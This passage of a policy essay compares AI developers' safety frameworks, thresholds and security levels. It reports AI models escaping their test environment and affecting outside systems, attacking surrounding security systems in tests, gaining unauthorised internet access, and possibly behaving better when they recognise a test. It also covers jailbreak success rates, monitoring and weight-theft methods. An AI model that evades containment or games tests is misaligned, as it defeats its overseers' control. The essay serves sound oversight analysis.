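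Google watches its own progress, but a speedup appears late in the figures. Anthropic partly avoids this delay because its threshold applies when it observes or expects a doubling. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. METR had wide access to internal data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outside scrutiny has still been useful. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a survey on the use of its models provided little evidence about overall risk.

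Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. Its plan calls for work on security, monitoring and alignment, with reports on the results. In the Roadmap, Anthropic had considered such automation plausible by early 2027 and expected to have met most of its goals by then. It timed its safeguards to that forecast, but the threshold came sooner. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, its deadline for comprehensive records of its AI development was still seven weeks away, and its deadline for the main security improvements was in July 2027. It may have some time left, since its decision rests partly on models it has yet to build.

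### The model that Anthropic held back without a threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The table in version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, which had taken effect on 2 April, covered known weapons, novel weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research, but had no threshold for cyberattacks.

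Anthropic's conduct in this episode counts in its favour, because it gave up some sales of its best model when no threshold in its policy required this. It also took account of the outside world by giving defenders a chance to use the model before attackers could. The episode is less reassuring about the policy, because without a threshold nobody outside the company could have predicted the restriction, and nobody can tell how dangerous the next model must be before Anthropic restricts it too.

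Version 3.4, published three months later, still has no row for cyberattacks, although Meta and Google have thresholds for them. This may be because Anthropic reserves the policy for the worst harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and considers most cyberattacks less severe. Anthropic addresses cyberattacks elsewhere, including in the Roadmap's goal on investigating attacks.

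### Anthropic's answers to the five questions

1. The list of risks comes from ways in which AI could contribute to a global catastrophe. Ease of measurement narrows it in one place, where Anthropic tests for automated AI research but not yet for automated research in energy, robotics or weapons. The table omits cyberattacks even though hacking ability led to Anthropic's best-known restriction of a model.

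2. Anthropic names its attackers more precisely than Meta or Google. They range from people with an undergraduate science degree to teams backed by leading states, and include insiders as senior as Anthropic's own chief executive. For novel weapons the baseline is a world with the best AI models of 2023. For automated research it is the pace of progress without much help from AI.

3. The weapons thresholds depend on what attackers lack. The threshold for automated research depends on Anthropic's own staff and past progress, and Anthropic gives no threat-based reason for requiring a doubling instead of, say, a 50 percent increase.

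4. The industry column says how strong safeguards should be for the danger, and the company column says what Anthropic expects to manage. No other framework examined so far separates the two so clearly. The cost of this clarity is that Anthropic no longer promises to wait until its own safeguards meet the higher standard.

5. Anthropic names no attack, theft or other outside event that would force it to revise a threshold. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and most of the later changes concerned definitions, reporting and governance. The new threshold for novel weapons is the clearest case of a revision that Anthropic attributes to its view of the threat.

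## OpenAI's framework: risks that can be measured, and the 2026 rewrite

Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework sets a threshold for cyberattacks, and one of OpenAI's models crossed it in 2026. The threshold is in version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Version 2 is therefore still the version to assess, along with several posts in which OpenAI explains how its practice has changed.

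### What OpenAI tracks and who decides

OpenAI focuses most on three abilities: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, which it calls "AI self-improvement". A risk must meet five criteria to join this list. Four resemble Meta's four tests, which OpenAI credits as an influence. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It gives the tools of 2021 as an example of a baseline for judging whether a harm is "net new".

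OpenAI's extra criterion is that the risk must be measurable, meaning that the company can "construct or adopt" tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Meta includes a similar requirement in its plausibility test. Because OpenAI treats plausibility and measurability separately, it can say whether it left out a risk because it was implausible or because it couldn't be measured. The tests don't have to exist yet, so whether a risk meets this criterion depends on OpenAI's own ability to build or adopt them.

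OpenAI chooses which risks to track by severity as well as measurability. It used to track persuasion, and recent models had reached "medium" on its persuasion scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI dropped the category because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, though the company covers manipulation in a separate document for regulators.

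Each tracked category has two thresholds. At the High level, a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, the model creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
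| Cyber | Removes obstacles to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

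The weapons and cyber thresholds start outside the company because they describe attackers or the defences attackers would meet. The self-improvement thresholds start from OpenAI's own researchers, much as Google's and Anthropic's start from theirs. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the normal pace, far faster than Anthropic's doubling. With Anthropic's example numbers, that would mean a yearly gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold for a doubled pace. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic promises mainly research, security work and reports.

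The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat models, reviews test results and recommends what to do. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a level. The group can also ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute over whether the preparedness team, which does this work, still exists. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, but OpenAI says it remains.

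### Should a risk have to be measurable?

A company that promises to act when a danger becomes "serious" can decide, once its product is finished, that the danger isn't serious yet. This is harder if it has already chosen the score at which it will act, because employees can cite that score in a meeting and a regulator can ask to see it later. Requiring risks to be measurable also keeps the list of risks short. A company that had to prepare for every danger anyone could describe would have few staff for each, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was ready for any of them.

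OpenAI's promises are harder to enforce than this suggests. It does not publish the indicative thresholds in the framework, and the final finding also reflects "holistic judgment". The framework is even vaguer about what safeguards must achieve once the promise applies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

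Critics can also object that OpenAI's measurability requirement, like Meta's plausibility test, selects dangers according to which tests are available. OpenAI places nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower tier, called Research Categories, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information, a reason unrelated to how many people such a weapon could kill. The lower tier also includes long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, and a model's ability and tendency to undermine its safeguards. OpenAI promises research on these abilities and sometimes extra safeguards, but it sets no High or Critical levels for them.

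In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and affected Hugging Face's systems. This behaviour was arguably closest to long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, two dangers in the lower tier. OpenAI had foreseen something like this in the cyber section of version 2, where it warned that a model able to bypass technical restrictions "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". But the safeguards listed beside that warning apply to "large-scale internal deployment", and the list doesn't mention testing.

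By 1 September OpenAI had built a test based on the incident. The test gave models very hard or impossible tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests when run without its usual safeguards. OpenAI had used a similar method in July, when it tested a new monitor by replaying internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved.

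Whether a risk is measurable depends partly on how much a company has spent on measuring it, so a missing test is a poor reason to leave a serious danger without a threshold. OpenAI could keep requiring tests and still set default safeguards for dangers that lack one, just as the IAEA advises governments to consider a design basis threat when information is scarce.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

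On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It slowed development, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

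Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write attack code for known flaws. A perfect score shows little about how much more a model can do, and OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and wrote far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, where it found new flaws and turned them into working attacks.

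These expert trials came closest to what the Critical definition describes, and they resemble a mock attack on a nuclear plant more than an exam. But the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples cover only a browser, one of its components and an operating system. Either OpenAI had more evidence or it interpreted the threshold cautiously. The threshold also depends on the world's defences, because it requires success against well-protected targets. If defenders fixed most of the flaws Astra can find, an equally skilled model might no longer meet the definition.

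The episode is good evidence for the measurability argument. OpenAI had written down a level of danger sixteen months earlier, and when a model approached it, the company delayed its best product. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the rest of its rule. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard". In August OpenAI paused some work on Astra but continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. On 28 August, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical, it restarted a large training run that it had put on hold.

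OpenAI can answer that it had specified the new controls by then, but outsiders cannot check whether they met the Critical standard, because version 2 does not define one and OpenAI does not appear to have published one since. In 2025 OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level.

### The safeguards and their cost

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user might get it to help with an attack, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

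OpenAI trained Astra to refuse malicious users more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. This isn't the chance of a successful attack, because real attempts are not independent and an attacker must also get past classifiers and checks on suspicious accounts, but it shows why OpenAI needs those other layers. Under version 2, OpenAI is supposed to set a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but *Path to Astra* does not say what refusal rate would have been too low.

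To prevent unauthorised actions, OpenAI relies on training and on monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work. Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in the test based on the July incident. *Path to Astra* does not report how many times OpenAI ran the test. Even 100 runs without an attack would still be compatible with a true attack rate of about 3 percent. A model might also behave better because it recognises the test.

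According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, initially limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planning to extend them to more defenders later. This decision depends on a view of the outside world, because restricted access helps only if defenders repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders currently have a "potentially temporary advantage", which they should use to make these repairs before attackers catch up.

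OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Monitoring half of the computing used to run all its models would therefore raise the total by about 10 percent. OpenAI has not disclosed the share it actually monitors and says customers will not pay the extra cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI also warns that the new safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defence and long tasks unrelated to security.

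### From pauses to safety cases

OpenAI explained its wider changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and expand monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also said that it needed a broader approach than the current Preparedness Framework and would revise the framework to cover both training and deployment.

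This is a substantial change of focus. Version 2 mainly covers what OpenAI must do before it releases a model, and it requires full safeguards during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI's tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI had not applied them to the models it was testing.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity that triggered its most serious kind of alert unless they could dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. After the September event,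 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, and OpenAI was working on a framework to codify the practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as normally supporting a decision to deploy a system. OpenAI wants to apply them earlier, which makes them harder to write because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do after further training, whereas an aircraft engineer can argue from a finished design. A safety case for training must therefore rest largely on the isolation and monitoring around the model, and show that these would hold even if the model turned out to be much stronger than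 expected.

The fullest account of the new approach is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it does not think training alone can yet make a model safe then. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's good behaviour, along with classifiers and monitoring.

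OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. This helps only after somebody gives the instruction, and in September the work continued long after a person started investigating. OpenAI also stops work automatically if its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, which may matter more.

The November account describes OpenAI's practices in more detail than version 2 does, but it doesn't replace the framework's thresholds. OpenAI has not yet said what a future model must be able to do before the strictest rules for training apply. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company called for thresholds that all leading developers would share.

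### A danger from inside the lab

The July incident counts against the view that safety planning should start from outside threats. No criminal, foreign government or rival caused it, so a company that planned only for outside attackers would have missed it. Such a company would also have missed similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, whose models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

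But nuclear planners also count disloyal employees as part of the threat, and an AI developer can treat its own model the same way. Before relying on a test environment to contain the model, the developer can assess what the model could do if it tried to get out.

OpenAI seems to have gone wrong at this step. Constantin reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. The safeguards already on its products would probably have prevented the incident, but the company needed a better description of the threat to know where to use them.

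Knowledge from inside the company is still indispensable. OpenAI can rerun its model under different conditions and read its reasoning, which no defender can do with a foreign spy. But testing also creates risks. To find out what a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse, and the models in the July incident had reduced safeguards for this reason. More serious testing therefore requires stronger protection of the test environment.

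OpenAI's strongest models now continually try to break through the barriers around its research systems. These tests resemble the mock attacks at nuclear plants and have a similar weakness, because the company being tested also runs them. Models from one developer may also share blind spots, so a barrier that stops today's models might not stop the next one. After the July incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigations, and outside teams could also join the regular tests.

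### OpenAI's answers to the five questions

1. The list of risks comes from possible routes to severe harm, but a risk needs a test that OpenAI can build or borrow before it gets a threshold. The lower tier keeps other dangers in view without saying how much of them would be too much.

2. For weapons, OpenAI distinguishes people with basic technical training from experts. For cyberattacks, it describes the targets and leaves the attackers unnamed. It also treats a misaligned model as a possible cause of harm in its own right. The baseline is the tools of 2021 for a novice seeking weapons and the work of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 for self-improvement.

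3. For weapons and cyberattacks, the level depends on whether a model makes known threats more common or new ones possible. For self-improvement it depends on the pace of OpenAI's own research, and OpenAI gives no threat-based reason for requiring progress to be five times as fast.

4. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is a standard based on danger, but OpenAI does not define what is sufficient. Its rule for Critical models is the firmest of the four companies', because it calls for a halt when OpenAI does not know what protection would be enough. The partial pause in August shows how much room the rule leaves. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a comparable model without similar safeguards.

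5. OpenAI reviews its tracked risks periodically and when it learns "significant new information", but it names no attack or theft that would force it to change a threshold. The decision to rewrite the framework followed two events inside the company, the July incident and Astra's test results.

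## Protecting models from theft and copying: safeguards set by naming the attacker

Refusals, classifiers and monitoring do nothing once someone has copied the weights, and running a copied model costs little. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. It estimates that the computing to run such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

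### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. It then listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with guns. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these against real systems. With the experts' help, RAND rated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method in a single operation.

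RAND used these scores to help determine the defences, generally putting a countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attacker could feasibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for stronger ones, so a company that worries only about criminals can leave out the defences against those eight.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND adds |
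|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, a programme against insider threats |
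| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, isolated storage |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND's security levels are the clearest outside-in scale in use, because RAND defined the attackers before choosing the defences, as nuclear regulators do with a design basis threat. It also kept a top level, SL5, that it thought no company could reach in 2024. If RAND had started from what companies could build, it would have had no reason to define that level. Feasibility did affect the SL5 measures, since RAND left out any that would need novel research, but it didn't change the definition of the attacker, so a company can still tell how far it falls short.

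RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 20 percent chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through 4 percent of attacks and four would let through 0.16 percent. This calculation holds only if the layers are independent, because a thief who takes over an account that opens all four has only one layer to defeat.

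The experts mostly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also considered limits on how fast data can leave extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy, which gives guards time to notice. Given these disagreements, a company that has taken every SL4 measure can't be sure of stopping an intelligence agency. It also can't tell from RAND's scale alone which level a given model needs, because that depends on what a thief could do with the model.

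Companies reveal little about the security levels they have reached. Writing in *Security* in May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American labs to be able to deploy SL5 within three years. The estimate is informal and now old, but if it was right, most labs could not then reliably stop a crime syndicate or one of their own employees. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn RAND's description of that level into requirements for AI data centres.

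### How Google chose its levels

Google recommends a security level for each of its critical capability levels and explains each choice.

| Danger | Level | Reason to protect the weights | Reason not to go higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build | The people a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Cyberattacks | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Defenders and society can adapt, and more security would slow innovation |
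| Manipulation | 2+ | None stated | Harm develops more slowly, society can defend itself, and more security would slow innovation |
| Acceleration of AI research | 3 | A thief could advance to more powerful models | The speedup comes from whole systems, so weights alone are worth less |
| Automation of AI research | 4 | A thief could quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities | None: Google accepts substantial costs to innovation |

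Google devised Level 2+, which adds to SL2 measures such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response, to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. RAND puts both kinds of attacker in the class that SL3 should stop, so Google is trying to stop some of the attackers SL3 covers without committing to SL3. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, which RAND did not intend as a standard. Google can therefore adopt better measures as it finds them, but outsiders have no checklist for judging its security.

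#### Weapons: the thief and the user

Google's argument about weapons compares the people who would benefit from a stolen model with the people who could steal one. This is a sound start, but it assumes that they are the same people. An industrial spy might steal a model for its commercial value and then lose control of the copy, or a disgruntled employee might post it online. A would-be terrorist would then only have to download it. RAND counts one such leak, or perhaps two, of models that were then among the best available, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

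Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose that each year would-be bioterrorists have a 0.1 percent chance of stealing a model themselves, and more skilled thieves have a 5 percent chance. Suppose also that one in ten thefts by the skilled thieves ends with the weights online. The bioterrorists' chance of getting the model is then about 0.6 percent a year, and five-sixths of that comes from thieves whom Google's argument leaves out.

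Google could reply that a state or company that steals a valuable model will want to keep it secret, and that level 2+ already guards against many skilled thieves. Its choice of level may therefore be right, but to show this, Google would have to estimate both how often stolen models spread and how well terrorists can hack.

#### Cyberattacks: the cost of stopping a state

For cyberattacks, Google concedes that states might want the model but recommends a security level not meant to stop them. This is partly because it expects the outside world to limit the damage after a theft, through automated defences and changes in people's behaviour. Defenders can do some of this in advance by repairing their software, but they can't respond to a theft they don't know about. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them.

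Google gave selected cyber defenders early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which makes the argument harder to defend. A theft would end their head start. Limited access also makes theft more attractive, because an attacker can't buy a subscription. Google says its security may exceed the recommended minimum, so Argon's weights may have had better protection than level 2+, but the framework does not require it.

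Google's other reason is that security can hamper innovation. Google states openly that this affected its decision, whereas American nuclear regulators did not make clear in 2003 where cost had affected theirs. But Google doesn't estimate the harm to innovation or say what level it would recommend if there were none. It is willing to accept a lot of harm for automated AI research, where it recommends SL4, though it insists that the whole industry must do the same. In practice it may also settle for less security if comparable models are no better protected.

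The recommendation for accelerated AI research depends on the claim that a thief needs more than the weights. If so, the code and know-how around the model also need protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same classes of attacker to this knowledge and identifies 44 ways to steal it. Some insights are small enough for an employee to pass on in a short conversation. Google's security levels cover only the weights. Google justifies not protecting them more by saying that a thief would need other things too, which is also a reason to set a level for its research secrets.

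### Anthropic takes some insiders off its list

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard also depended on a list of attackers. Habryka's LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the list from version 2.2 of the company's policy. Anthropic had to keep its model weights "highly protected" against most theft attempts by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and employees, among others. It left out state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, along with about ten other groups of similar ability.

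On 14 May 2025, in what it called a "minor revision", Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers its safeguards were meant to stop. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated insider". The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because the group included anyone, whatever their skill, who had continuing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

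The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives reasons based on the threat. For known types of weapon, Anthropic worried about many people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than from theft. It also thought that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. For models that could automate entry-level AI research, it worried mainly that the models themselves might sabotage the company's work, which they could do without anyone stealing the weights.

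#### Did the standard change to fit the security?

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May, eight days after the change, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed this protection but could not rule it out, so it applied the standard as a precaution. Critics suspected that Anthropic's security did not meet the old standard and that it had lowered the standard to match the security it had ready. Anthropic's policy required it to upgrade its safeguards once it could not show that a model was below the threshold. If it had reached that point before 14 May without adequate security, it might have breached the policy.

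The timing also fits innocent explanations. Anthropic might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep, or it might have finished its threat analysis just before the launch.

Internal records could settle the question with information that the public change log lacks. A security assessment from before 14 May would show whether Anthropic met the old standard. Dated drafts would show whether staff made the argument about jailbreaks before or after they saw that assessment, much as GAO used earlier drafts to trace the changes to the nuclear threat. Records of when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and of how many employees fell into the excluded group, would also help.

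Anthropic's reasons might be good whatever its motive. Its argument about weapons is plausible, since a person who finds a universal jailbreak can quickly share it with thousands of others. But exempting insiders has a practical weakness, because outside hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. RAND observes that protection against insiders also reduces the risk from attackers who pose as them. Anthropic no longer had to stop a privileged employee, but it still had to stop a crime syndicate using that employee's account, which would be hard to do without protections that also work against the employee.

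The argument about AI research is weaker. A model that can do AI research is valuable to any rival or government that wants to catch up. Google recommends stronger protection for the weights of such models than for those of models that can help with weapons, largely for this reason. Anthropic now recommends that all developers guard against theft by leading states and misuse by their most privileged employees once they reach its threshold for automated research. That threshold is higher than the one in its 2025 policy, so Anthropic hasn't contradicted itself, but models below the new threshold could still be worth stealing.

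#### Who counts as an insider?

Habryka's objection was about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run Claude in their data centres. With an executive's approval, an espionage team at one of these companies could get physical access to the machines that hold the weights. Corporate espionage teams were on Anthropic's list, so Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

Anthropic staff replied that the May change had excluded such people because they counted as insiders. Habryka thought hardly any reader would call another company's executives insiders, and estimated that this reading expanded the excluded group from 50–100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. The employee had understood the definition to mean people with that access, and was unsure why the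 policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights".

Even Habryka considered this kind of theft unlikely. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Another participant said Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, though Habryka doubted that such designs would withstand unlimited physical access. The Anthropic employee said that at this level of capability the main worry was individuals and small terrorist groups, not rival companies. That is a reasonable view of the threat, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise, in its standard, to protect against corporate spies. Habryka could raise the objection because Anthropic had named its attackers, but the two sides could not settle it without an agreed definition of an insider.

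### What companies promise for their most dangerous models

Anthropic's current policy names attackers most clearly in its column of industry-wide recommendations. For known weapons, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is roughly what SL2 should stop. For novel weapons and automated research, it recommends roughly SL4 security. Under these recommendations, developers subject to a credible safety regime would not need to guard against each other.

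The SL4 recommendation became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. In the column for its own commitments, Anthropic promises security research but not SL4.

Meta does not specify which kinds of attackers its security must stop. For models in its high tier, it promises tighter access controls and other protections against theft, without qualification. In the critical tier, where a theft would do the most harm, it promises only protections that are "technically feasible and commercially practicable."

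According to Meta's framework, strict limits on who can use the weights are "functionally incompatible" with active development, which requires a larger team. Some of RAND's experts thought a company could not secure its weights without cutting access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

A developer in this position can also stop working on the model until it has a solution. Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". But it doesn't say what happens if the security needed for this is commercially impracticable. If Meta would stop, the exception has no effect, and if it would continue, commercial considerations would determine how much protection its most dangerous models get.

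### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model can do without stealing the weights. In distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. RAND includes this among its 38 methods. At SL3, it recommends limiting how many requests a user can make with one set of credentials, but a company that controls thousands of accounts can get around such a limit.

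Distillation also fits RAND's scale less well than burglary or hacking does. RAND combines money, skill, staff and access into a single ranking, but a distiller mainly needs money and accounts. A well-funded company with no hackers might be better at distillation than a criminal gang that could break into the company's network. RAND's experts agreed they were very uncertain how feasible such AI-specific attacks were.

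Anthropic's lower standard, ASL-2, required protection against distillation until October 2024, when the company removed the requirement. It explained that models under ASL-2 had not reached potentially harmful capability thresholds, and that distillation "remains a concern for more capable models". This was a sensible reason based on the threat, since a copy of a harmless model is probably harmless too. But Anthropic has since built models that need stronger protection, and its current policy contains no provision on distillation.

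Meanwhile, the threat has become easier to name. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

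Google's and Meta's frameworks have no provision on distillation either, possibly because the companies see it as a commercial problem that they can handle by closing accounts and enforcing their terms. Safeguards also give some protection, because a copy can't learn how to make a weapon from a model that refuses to explain it. But a copy can learn programming, planning and research skills from ordinary answers, and much of that skill is useful for cyberattacks or for building more powerful AI. The company that makes the copy also decides what the copy will refuse.

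A developer could test how much this matters by distilling its own model. It would estimate how many answers a well-funded company could collect before anyone noticed, train a copy on that many, and give the copy the same dangerous-capability tests it gave the original. If the copy came close to a threshold, the developer would know roughly how many answers it could let one customer collect.

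## How the frameworks treat rivals with weaker safeguards

A company can release a model with weak safeguards just as easily whether it built the model itself or copied a rival's. If one developer turns away a malicious user, that user can then go to another. Other developers are therefore part of the threat environment, and a company whose safety plan starts from outside threats has to consider them.

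Considering rivals with weaker safeguards can lead a lab to loosen its safety plan as well as tighten it. If the next town along the river has no flood wall, water can run round behind the engineer's wall, and she might reasonably doubt that a fourth metre of brick is worth the money. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules for the equivalent situation in AI, and the rules differ mainly in what the company must prove or admit before it accepts weaker safeguards.

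### What each company allows itself

When Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse level, its reviewers may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. If another company's model is at the same level with less effective safeguards, Google considers its own release "less likely to materially increase risk". Google sets no other conditions for this reasoning, such as a public announcement or board approval.

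Google leaves rivals' models out of the equivalent list for its AI research levels. This makes sense, because those levels partly concern a model that might sabotage Google's own work, and that sabotage would be no less harmful if a rival had an equally untrustworthy model.

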